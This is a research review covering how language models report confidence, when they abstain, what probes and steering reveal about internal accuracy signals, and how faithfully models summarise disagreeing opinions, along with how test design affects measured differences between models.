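Models asked for a number tend to reuse the same few. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, point out that GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions in an earlier test. They instead showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. After up to 15 such comparisons per question, they turned the choices into scores with methods that also rank players in games. One of these, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that

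P(question i beats question j) = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

where s is a question's score. A question with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons, and the method looks for the scores that best fit the model's choices.

The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They let each model skip the questions it was least sure of and averaged its accuracy over every possible cut-off. The table shows how many percentage points the comparisons added to this average. The second column is the fairer test because repeated sampling also used up to 15 calls per question.

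| Model | Gain over a single stated number | Gain over repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little from the comparisons, which Shrivastava and colleagues attribute to its numerical ratings already being good. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, so part of its disadvantage came from using a numerical scale. The comparisons also depended on more than how hard the questions looked, since GPT-4o's average fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when it could not see its own answers.

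The method produces only a ranking. A user who wants to know whether an answer has an 80% chance of being right would still need a set of questions with known answers to convert the scores into probabilities.

### Choosing whether to answer

A model could also use its confidence without reporting it, for example by declining questions it would probably get wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton tested this in four phases. They analysed GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

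In the first phase, the models had to pick an answer. The researchers measured confidence in two ways before giving the models the option to abstain. They calculated it from token probabilities, corrected with a temperature fitted on other questions, and they asked the models to state it in a separate turn.

The second phase added that option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The researchers then fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

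P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty))

"Difficulty" here is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right, so a higher value means an easier question. A model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the weighted sum is zero, which gives the implied threshold:

threshold = −(b₀ + b₂ × difficulty) ÷ b₁

For Gemma 3 27B, b₀ was 2.692, b₁ was −5.575 and b₂ was −0.837. With an average difficulty of 0.66, the confidence threshold is (2.692 − 0.552) ÷ 5.575 = 0.38. Gemma therefore tended to answer when its confidence was above 38%.

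| Model | Share of questions abstained on | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% |

The 77% threshold for GPT-4o is doubtful, because the published coefficients for a regression on confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) imply a threshold of 56%. With either figure, thresholds differ widely between models, so two models with the same confidence in an answer can decide differently whether to give it.

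The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. DeepSeek, by contrast, abstained on 82% of the same questions. Llama may have had a very low confidence threshold for answering, or it may have largely disregarded the option to abstain.

Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search found relevant text on Wikipedia. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of each of these. This is still a correlation, so the third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention.

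### Shifting the signal inside Gemma

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. If there were only two numbers, each list would be a point on a graph. The points for confident answers might cluster around (4, 3) and those for unsure answers around (1, 2). The arrow from the unsure cluster to the confident one, (3, 1), would be a direction for confidence. Real directions work the same way, with thousands of numbers instead of two.

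Researchers can show that information is present in a model's activations by measuring how far they lie along a direction, using a formula called a linear probe. They can also steer the model, adding a multiple of that direction to its activations while it runs, to test whether changing the information changes the output.

Steering requires access to a model's activations, and the researchers did it only in Gemma 3 27B. For the steering direction, they used the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on 25 where the preference was weak. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards confidence cut the rate to 7.0%, and the strongest steering away from confidence raised it to 66.5%.

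This is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents Gemma's confidence that its answer is right. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the direction may partly represent willingness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so that shift is very close to the decision it is supposed to explain.

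In the fourth phase, the researchers told all four models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Raising the threshold made every model abstain more. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

in percentage points. At 80% confidence this gives 46%. GPT-4o therefore abstained more often than not once the instructed threshold passed 46%, although the instruction called for an answer up to 80%. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, where 1 would mean that the model weighed its confidence and the instruction equally.

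Gemma hardly ever abstained with the original instruction. The researchers had another model rephrase it in 20 ways and used the version that worked best. Changing the wording was enough to get Gemma to abstain more often, and Llama 3.1 70B might have responded to a different prompt too.

### Why stated confidence predicted abstention

Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60 for the four language models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token-probability confidence. Yet adding stated confidence to the logistic model improved its predictions of whether each language model would abstain, even when the logistic model already included token probabilities.

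A model's stated confidence can help predict what it will do without helping predict whether it is right. Suppose a model reports low confidence on all chemistry questions and often abstains on them, although it is as accurate on them as on other questions. Its stated confidence would help predict when it abstains but not when it makes mistakes.

The researchers propose that abstention depends on two partly separate signals. Token probabilities reflect how strongly the model favours one option over the others, while stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the chosen answer. Probes in Gemma support this explanation. They predicted both kinds of confidence from activations just before the answer, and neither kind could substitute for the other.

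The same activations predicted whether Gemma was right no better than token probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.62 respectively. In this experiment, the activations contained more information than the model's outputs about its behaviour, but not about its accuracy. This counts against the strongest version of the view that models know more than they report.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that at the line break right after its answer, before the request for a rating, Gemma 3 27B has already formed the confidence it will state. When they replaced the activations at that line break with those from a low-confidence question, Gemma's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Their experiments also pointed to the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning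 model.

Gemma's activations after the answer explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10%. Stated confidence is therefore more than a rough report of token probabilities. But on trivia questions, it distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

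### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Other researchers have looked for information about accuracy itself. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict from a model's hidden states whether its code will be correct before the model writes any of it, even after controlling for prompt length.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares the direction for accuracy with the direction for stated confidence in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Miao and Ungar measured accuracy by having a model answer each question 50 times. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe's estimate correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

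The two directions were almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Moving the activations along one direction would therefore hardly change their position along the other. Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information needed for accurate confidence scores but fail to use it when writing those scores.

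The small cosine is close to what chance would produce, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When the researchers compared sets of ten directions, the average angle was between 76 and 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. This suggests that the two signals are unrelated rather than specially arranged to be perpendicular.

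The result also depended on the method and the prompt. With directions calculated from differences between averages, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model also had to solve the problem in the same reply.

The researchers then steered each model's stated confidence to match its internal estimate of its accuracy. For each question, a probe predicted the accuracy before the model answered. The researchers applied the amount of steering that had produced stated confidence equal to that prediction on other questions. The table gives the ECE on a set of mathematics problems.

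| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 0.21 to 0.07, as one would expect if the models differed mainly in how they report their confidence. However, the researchers had trained each probe on questions with known answers and adjusted its estimates using others, and that outside information accounts for some of the improvement. The probe also made its estimate before the model answered, so it could detect questions that the model tends to get wrong but not a particular bad answer.

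Steering shows that the direction for stated confidence controls the number a model writes. The researchers read the direction for accuracy but never changed it, so they have not shown that the models use it.

The direction for stated confidence also seems to survive post-training. Directions taken from base models worked in the tuned versions, and the strongest downward push reduced the average stated confidence of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 88% to 11%. This experiment did not test whether the accuracy signal survives equally well.

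### Signals that a probe can read and signals that a model uses

A probe may find information that has little effect on a model's answers. Kumaran and colleagues could read Gemma's confidence from activations at several points in the text where steering had no effect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected when an earlier value in a problem was wrong. Replacing that value sharply reduced the probes' error signal, but accuracy did not improve in proportion.

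Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this more directly in Gemma 2 9B. They took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into thousands of simpler features. Of the 100 features that most closely matched the probe's direction, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

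The researchers then removed small sets of features and counted how often the model switched between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% of the answers, compared with about 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. They had instructed the model to answer deceptively, so the result may not apply to ordinary questions about confidence.

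Some causal evidence suggests that models have an internal signal of correctness. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate right answers from common misconceptions in 11 models. When they steered Qwen2 7B along the probe's direction as it wrote its own answers, its error rate went from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Steering along a random direction had almost no effect. Five other tuned models showed the same pattern. The probe's direction influences what the models write, but most errors remained even with the strongest steering.

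The probes did better than asking the model only on certain questions. For Qwen2 7B, P(True) was close to guessing on misconceptions, with an AUROC of 0.48, while the internal signal reached 0.93. On three ordinary sets of questions, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95, about as well as the internal signal. A hidden signal would help most with misconceptions, because a model that has learned a popular falsehood will tend to call it true.

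Even there, the probe may have learned something specific to the test. Probes trained only on misconceptions had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on other questions. Training on several sets at once raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for tuned models with at least a billion parameters, but barely helped the small GPT-2 models.

The internal signal also differs between models. On misconceptions, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, and it generally rose with size within a family. Differences in how models report their confidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, because some models have less information to report. Cho and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and tuning, because all their models below a billion parameters were base models and all the larger ones were tuned.

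## The view that ability decides how well a model combines opinions

If ability explains why some models combine opinions better than others, a larger or newer model should give a more faithful summary of the same disagreement. On a rival view, ability matters mainly when the model must combine the opinions itself. If a fixed procedure combines them and the model only puts the result into words, a weak model might do as well as a strong one.

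Most studies use a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, as a stand-in for ability. Size is easy to compare within a family of open models, but developers of commercial models rarely publish it.

### Eighteen models and 3,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests the ability view on a large scale using DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings. Five of its ten questions have two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance. The other five are open-ended, such as how AI has changed people's lives.

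Before comparing the 18 models, the researchers needed people's judgements of such summaries. Five models wrote 750 summaries, and six new participants judged each one, for a total of 4,500 judgements. Each participant first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary on the same four points. The researchers trained their judge model on 3,600 of these judgements and tested it on the other 900.

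The 18 models then summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion it was based on. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3 0.6B to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. The range looks narrow partly because a rating of 1 corresponds to 0.25 and a rating of 5 to 0.75, which leaves the ends of the scale for comparisons between summaries. On the five-point scale, the best and worst models were a little over half a point apart.

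The Qwen3 family shows the effect of size most clearly. Two of its models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table lists the models by how many they use.

| Qwen3 model | Parameters in use per token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.550 |
| 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0.583 |
| 30B | 3 billion | 0.571 |
| 4B | 4 billion | 0.575 |
| 8B | 8 billion | 0.575 |
| 14B | 14 billion | 0.584 |
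| 235B | 22 billion | 0.593 |
| 32B | 32 billion | 0.609 |

Except for the 1.7B model, which scored about as well as the 14B, no model outscored one with more parameters in use. This supports the ability view. The commercial models fit it less well, because the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored slightly above GPT-5, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.605) scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.594).

All of these scores depend on the judge. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next best judge in that comparison. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the judge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23, depending on the measure. Its ranking of five models had a correlation of 0.70 with people's ranking, but two random rankings of five models would agree at least that well about 12% of the time.

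### Longer lists and different orders

Scores rose as the number of opinions went from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. The first hundred people may instead have already voiced most of the common views, in which case 200 more opinions would have added little.

The experiment in the paper's appendix found no meaningful order bias, although the paper lists one among its contributions and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the work as evidence that summaries depend on the order of the input. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3 30B summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions on two questions, and the researchers checked how well the summaries represented the opinions at each position. The scores went up and down along the list with no consistent trend. This is only weak evidence about the other 16 models,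 and the researchers looked for a trend along the list, not for changes after reshuffling it.

### Minority opinions

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions for each of the questions on tariffs and AI, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

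A second method identified unusual opinions from their text rather than from how participants saw themselves. It converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked out the most isolated tenth. One of these opinions was that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and another came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups, so chance does not explain the gaps.

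The two methods picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Many of those who placed themselves in a minority held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly. Summaries therefore seem to lose both hesitant and unusual opinions. A fair summary of 1,000 accounts of AI can leave out a mention of kombucha, but there is a stronger case for including an opposing view on tariffs.

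The gap varied little between models. When the researchers applied the second method to all ten questions, each of the 18 models had an average gap between 0.031 and 0.040. The better models wrote better summaries overall, but they were not much fairer to unusual opinions. Greater ability may even make a model more likely to follow the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that larger models in three families tended to do so more, although the effect was strong only in Qwen 2.5.

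### When the largest model is not the fairest

News summaries give further reason to doubt that fairness grows steadily with size. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarize sets of articles about the same event from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. They scored the summaries on five measures, including the share of neutral sentences, the balance between political sides and the share of the articles' names that the summary kept. Medium-sized models did best overall in each family: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

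Larger models still generally did better than the smallest ones. The evidence that mid-sized models do best is weaker. It rests partly on the area each model covered on a five-axis chart, which changes with the order of the axes. The scoring also relied on automatic classifiers, which used one political label per publisher rather than one per article. The order of the articles did not significantly affect any of the measures.

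*MÖVE* (2026), a test of models for the German public sector, suggests that large models are a safer choice for answering questions from supplied documents, though some small ones do just as well. Models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.81 on average for faithfulness to the documents, and those with at most 20 billion scored 0.61. The small models ranged from 0.20 to 0.81, with the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scoring highest.

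### Newer models and conflicting studies

In tests from late 2026, the strongest models were clearly better than the others, at least at recognising disagreement. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models 3,602 medical and biological questions, each with two to four research abstracts. The models first had to say whether the studies agreed, only seemed to conflict, really conflicted or failed to answer the question. GPT-6.1 Terra was right 79% of the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash 78% and the older Gemma 3 27B 50%. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B reached 59%, so size alone does not explain the ranking.

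The questions were much harder when the studies really conflicted. On 780 such questions, expert reviewers had chosen the conclusion with the better evidence, for example by preferring a randomised trial to a preliminary study. Even when the prompt gave the type of conflict and a rule for handling it, the models matched the reviewers' conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. This help raised the share of answers that followed the required procedure by 10 percentage points on average, but it raised agreement with the reviewers by only 0.9 points.

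In 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to a main conclusion. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user wants. Cattan and colleagues think a model should respond to conflicting research by describing the debate neutrally. The stronger models committed to a conclusion more often. In 42% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's failures, it chose a conclusion that one of the studies supported but the reviewers had not preferred. Zhang and colleagues accept that these conclusions can have some support, so the low scores partly reflect different judgements about the evidence.

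### Combining the opinions before the model writes

Under the rival view, a separate procedure combines the opinions instead of the model, as when Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues averaged the models' labels for restaurant reviews. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) applied a more formal procedure, belief merging, to film reviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes belief merging as combining independent and equally reliable sources into one consistent set of statements.

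The researchers used 914 films with an average of 94 short reviews each. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read every review and extracted the critic's opinion of up to seven aspects, such as plot, performances and pacing. In the simplest case, each opinion is either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). The procedure then considers every possible verdict on the film, meaning every combination of ones and zeros, and measures its total distance from the critics:

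D(w) = sum over critics c and aspects j of |wⱼ − cⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the verdict on aspect j and cⱼ is the critic's score for it. The verdict with the smallest total wins. Suppose three critics judge the plot and the acting of a film. The first likes both (1, 1), the second likes only the plot (1, 0) and the third likes neither (0, 0).

| Possible verdict | Distance from first critic | From second | From third | Total |
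|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plot, good acting (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Good plot, poor acting (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor plot, good acting (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Poor plot, poor acting (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The winning verdict is a good plot with poor acting. A majority vote on each aspect gives the same result, because a verdict gets one point each time a critic disagrees with it on an aspect, such as one point for every critic who disliked the acting if the verdict calls it good. The total is therefore smallest when the verdict on each aspect matches the majority's. If the critics tie on an aspect, the procedure averages the winning verdicts and gives that aspect 0.5. If critics can give scores between 0 and 1, an aspect counts as good when its mean score is above 0.5.

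Aghaebe and colleagues present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting, but the version in their appendix amounts to a majority vote on each aspect. The two methods can differ when some combinations of verdicts are ruled out. Suppose a film is worth seeing if and only if both the plot and the acting are good. One critic likes both and recommends the film, another likes only the plot, and a third likes only the acting. By majority vote, the plot is good, the acting is good and the film is not worth seeing, which breaks the rule. Belief merging would allow only combinations that obey the rule. The appendix sets no such rules for films. Pigozzi (2021), in *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, describes a related property called majority preservation, which requires a procedure to choose the majority positions on the separate issues if those positions are consistent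 with one another.

After merging, a language model wrote a sentence for the verdict on each aspect, then turned the sentences into a summary. For comparison, the same models received all the reviews at once and combined them unaided. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of ten. The table shows how well the summaries covered the important opinions and how clearly they expressed disagreement.

| Model | Coverage, unaided | Coverage, after merging | Disagreement, unaided | Disagreement, after merging |
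|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Merging brought the two Llama models up to the level of the others, as the rival view predicts. Size alone does not explain why they had lagged, since Qwen3 4B did well unaided and Llama 3.1 8B, with twice as many parameters, did not. In the outputs the paper prints for one film, both Llama models responded with code or instructions instead of a summary, so they may have failed to follow the prompt rather than to weigh the opinions. A different prompt that had the models answer questions about the reviews first raised the coverage scores of both Llama models to between 4 and 5 but lowered those of both Qwen models to between 5 and 5.5.

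The procedure didn't remove the need for ability either, because a much larger model had already read the reviews. It also discards information. If critics split 48 to 46, the verdict is the same as if all 94 agreed, so the model writing the summary can say that the acting was good and the plot was weak, but not that critics disagreed about the acting. This may be why GPT-5 expressed disagreement less clearly after merging, but it makes the other models' high disagreement scores puzzling. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrasts between aspects, although its instructions asked about disagreements between reviewers.

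Giving models a rubric has a similar drawback. *When Models Disagree* (2026) studies how models interpret public comments on proposed regulations, and finds larger differences between models than between prompts. An expert's rubric eliminated the models' deep disagreements about what the comments meant, but it suppressed those disagreements rather than resolving them.

### Whose speeches a summary leaves out

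A procedure can also divide the work into smaller steps without reducing the opinions to votes. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested this on 50 debates from the European Parliament, with 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006. Five models summarised each debate in one go and also in steps:

1. Summarise each speech separately, listing its issues, positions, arguments and proposals.
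2. Summarise all the positions together, then all the issues, all the arguments and all the proposals.
3. Combine these four summaries into one.

To check whether a summary was fair to each speaker, the researchers had another model reconstruct from it what each person had said, then measured how similar in meaning the reconstruction was to the original speech. This catches errors that ordinary scores largely miss. In an invented debate about buying doughnuts for an office, swapping two speakers' positions lowered the ordinary score only from 0.79 to 0.72, but the speaker-by-speaker score fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

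The researchers fitted a curve to each model's scores to show how the scores varied with when a person spoke. The table gives each curve's values at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from the published coefficients. A higher score means the model preserved more of the speech accurately.

| Model | Start, in one go | Middle, in one go | End, in one go | Start, in steps | Middle, in steps | End, in steps |
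|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the models worked in one go, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma favoured late ones and left out many people in the middle. GPT-5 treated speakers the most equally. Working in steps made every model treat speakers more equally, partly by giving less attention to those who spoke first. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias.

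The steps still did not make the models equal. In the middle of a debate, GPT-5 scored 0.47 and Gemma 0.09. The procedure mostly affected how evenly a model treated the speakers, while the choice of model had a much larger effect on how much of their speeches was kept. Phi-4 scored low even though it had matched the large models in *MÖVE*, so ability on one task may not carry over to another.

These order effects don't necessarily contradict the results from DeliberationBank. Its opinions were short and often similar, so a summary could omit one person's comment and still represent that person through someone else's, while the parliamentary test required each position to appear under the right name. GPT-5 also showed only a weak order effect in the debates, and one of the two models in the DeliberationBank test was a smaller version of GPT-5.

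Working in steps did not remove other biases. The Claude models represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, even when they worked from the Parliament's official English translations, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest may already have lost some of the content. The Claude summaries also included more of what left-of-centre speakers said than of what others said. A similar political bias was measurable in Phi-4's summaries only when the model worked in steps, because its single-step summaries left out too many speakers to compare the parties.

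## The view that much of the measured difference comes from the test

A gap between two models on a test is partly a real difference and partly a product of the test. The result depends on which questions or reviewers the test happened to include, how the researchers worded the prompt and scored the replies, and whether some models had already seen the answers. On this view, many reported gaps between model families would shrink or reverse if another team repeated the test with different but equally reasonable choices.

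### Drawing the reviewers again

In November 2026, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues compared how much a restaurant ranking depends on the model's replies with how much it depends on the reviewers. Five models small enough to run on one graphics card labelled 474 reviews of four London restaurants, with GPT-5.2 as a hosted model for comparison. Three small models labelled 600 reviews of twelve Madrid restaurants. Each model labelled every review ten times because its replies varied.

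The researchers then resampled the data, drawing new samples of the same size with some items repeated and others left out. In one version, they kept the same reviewers and redrew each model's replies. In the other, they kept the model's labels and redrew the reviewers, 132 people in London and 599 in Madrid. They repeated each version 20,000 times and counted how often the original winner still came first.

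| City and model | Winner's lead (scale 0 to 4) | Same winner, replies redrawn | Same winner, reviewers redrawn | Restaurants that could be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.017 | 85.8% | 47.4% | 4 of 4 |
| London, Ministral 3 8B | 0.024 | 90.3% | 53.8% | 4 of 4 |
| London, Gemma 4 31B | 0.077 | 100.0% | 71.1% | 4 of 4 |
| London, Ornith 35B | 0.065 | 100.0% | 70.7% | 4 of 4 |
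| London, Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.036 | 99.9% | 61.3% | 4 of 4 |
| London, GPT-5.2 | 0.134 | 100.0% | 81.2% | 4 of 4 |
| Madrid, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.034 | 98.7% | 55.9% | 5 of 12 |
| Madrid, Ministral 3 8B | 0.030 | 88.9% | 56.8% | 8 of 12 |
| Madrid, Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.128 | 100.0% | 90.1% | 6 of 12 |

Getting the same winner on repeated runs does not show that a ranking is reliable. Running Gemma 4 31B again on the London reviews would nearly always give the same winner, but with a new draw of reviewers, the winner would change more than a quarter of the time.

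For the last column, the researchers compared every pair of restaurants and ruled one out only if another beat it by more than sampling error could explain. In London, the gap had to be roughly 0.25 to 0.42 points, and the largest lead was 0.134. No model identified a single winner in either city. The reviewers' star ratings didn't identify one either, and left two candidates in London and seven in Madrid, so the main problem was that the opinions were too close to separate the restaurants.

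This makes some apparent differences between models much less interesting. Gemma 4 E4B was the only model that preferred The Ivy to J. Sheekey, but the two restaurants' star ratings differed by only 0.01 points. The rate at which models kept their winner when the reviewers changed ranged from 47% to 81% in London, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Adding reviewers would have been a better use of effort than asking the models more often, which would hardly have helped. With ten replies per review, randomness in the replies contributed at most 4.3% as much variance to the winner's lead as the choice of reviewers did. One to five replies per review were enough to keep that figure below 10%.

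Some differences between models remained when the researchers drew a new set of reviewers. The labels from Gemma 4 31B, Ornith 35B and Qwen 3.6 35B matched the star ratings more closely than GPT-5.2's did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.82 compared with 0.78. The restaurants were also unusually close in quality. If one had been much better than the rest, a new set of reviewers would rarely have changed the winner.

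### Rounding, spacing and settings

Those rankings used unrounded averages. Rounding makes the scores more sensitive to a single reply. Suppose a model labels a review "positive" (3) five times and "neutral" (2) five times. The mean is 2.5, which rounds up to 3. If one "positive" had been "neutral", the mean would be 2.4 and the rounded score would drop a whole point to 2. In the experiment, rounding the mean review scores, or replacing them with rounded medians or majority votes, roughly doubled the random variation left in the scores.

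Rounding can also change the winner. Gemma 4 E4B's labels ranked The Ivy first in London when fractions were kept. The same labels ranked J. Sheekey first under rounded means or medians, and under a majority vote with ties going to the higher label.

When the researchers rounded only the review scores, the London restaurants still had four different averages, because averaging about a hundred whole numbers usually produces a fraction. The ranking collapsed only when they also rounded the final scores.

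Rounding can even make a ranking look more stable. When a panel of the five small models used majority votes instead of means for the review scores, J. Sheekey's lead grew from 0.037 to 0.086, and it stayed first in 74% of redrawn crowds, up from 61%. But the number of distinct review scores fell from 171 to 5, so the panel had less information about the reviews. Stability alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer a method or a model.

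Other choices had similar effects. Moving "negative" from 1 to 0.5 on the scale and "positive" from 3 to 3.5 changed Gemma 4 E4B's winner in London. Having the models always choose the most probable token, rather than sample, changed the winner for both Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 8B. To make the comparison equal, the researchers ran every model at a temperature of 1, although Ministral's default is 0.15. A higher temperature makes replies more random, so some of Ministral's unsteadiness came from this setting.

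### Why averaging models cannot widen the best lead

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues proved that averaging several models, an obvious response to these unstable rankings, can't separate two restaurants more clearly than the best single model does.

Suppose k models each score every review, and let vₘ(A) be the average score that model m gives restaurant A. Because all models score the same reviews and count equally, it makes no difference whether one averages over the models or over the reviews first. The panel's score is

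v(A) = (v₁(A) + v₂(A) + … + vₖ(A)) ÷ k

Subtracting the same expression for restaurant B gives

v(A) − v(B) = average over the models of (vₘ(A) − vₘ(B))

The panel's lead is the average of its members' leads, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In London, four of the five small models put J. Sheekey ahead of The Ivy, by 0.077, 0.065, 0.036 and 0.024 points, and the fifth put The Ivy ahead by 0.017. The panel therefore put J. Sheekey ahead by 0.037, less than half of the largest lead.

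Averaging makes the result more repeatable because random variation in the models' replies partly cancels out. The variance from this source is the members' average variance divided by the number of members. The London panel's winner stayed the same every time the researchers redrew the replies, but only 61% of the time when they redrew the reviewers. A panel also removes the need to know in advance which model is best.

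The proof covers plain averages, and its limit does not always hold for other rules, such as medians or unequal weights. The proof also concerns the size of a lead, not whether the lead is right. If the model with the widest lead has misread the reviews, a panel that narrows that lead is an improvement.

### Answers that leaked into the training data

A model may do well on a question because its training data contained the answer. Douven examined this in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), using 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Fifteen models estimated the probability of each event without searching the web. Five were small open models run locally, and ten were cloud models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

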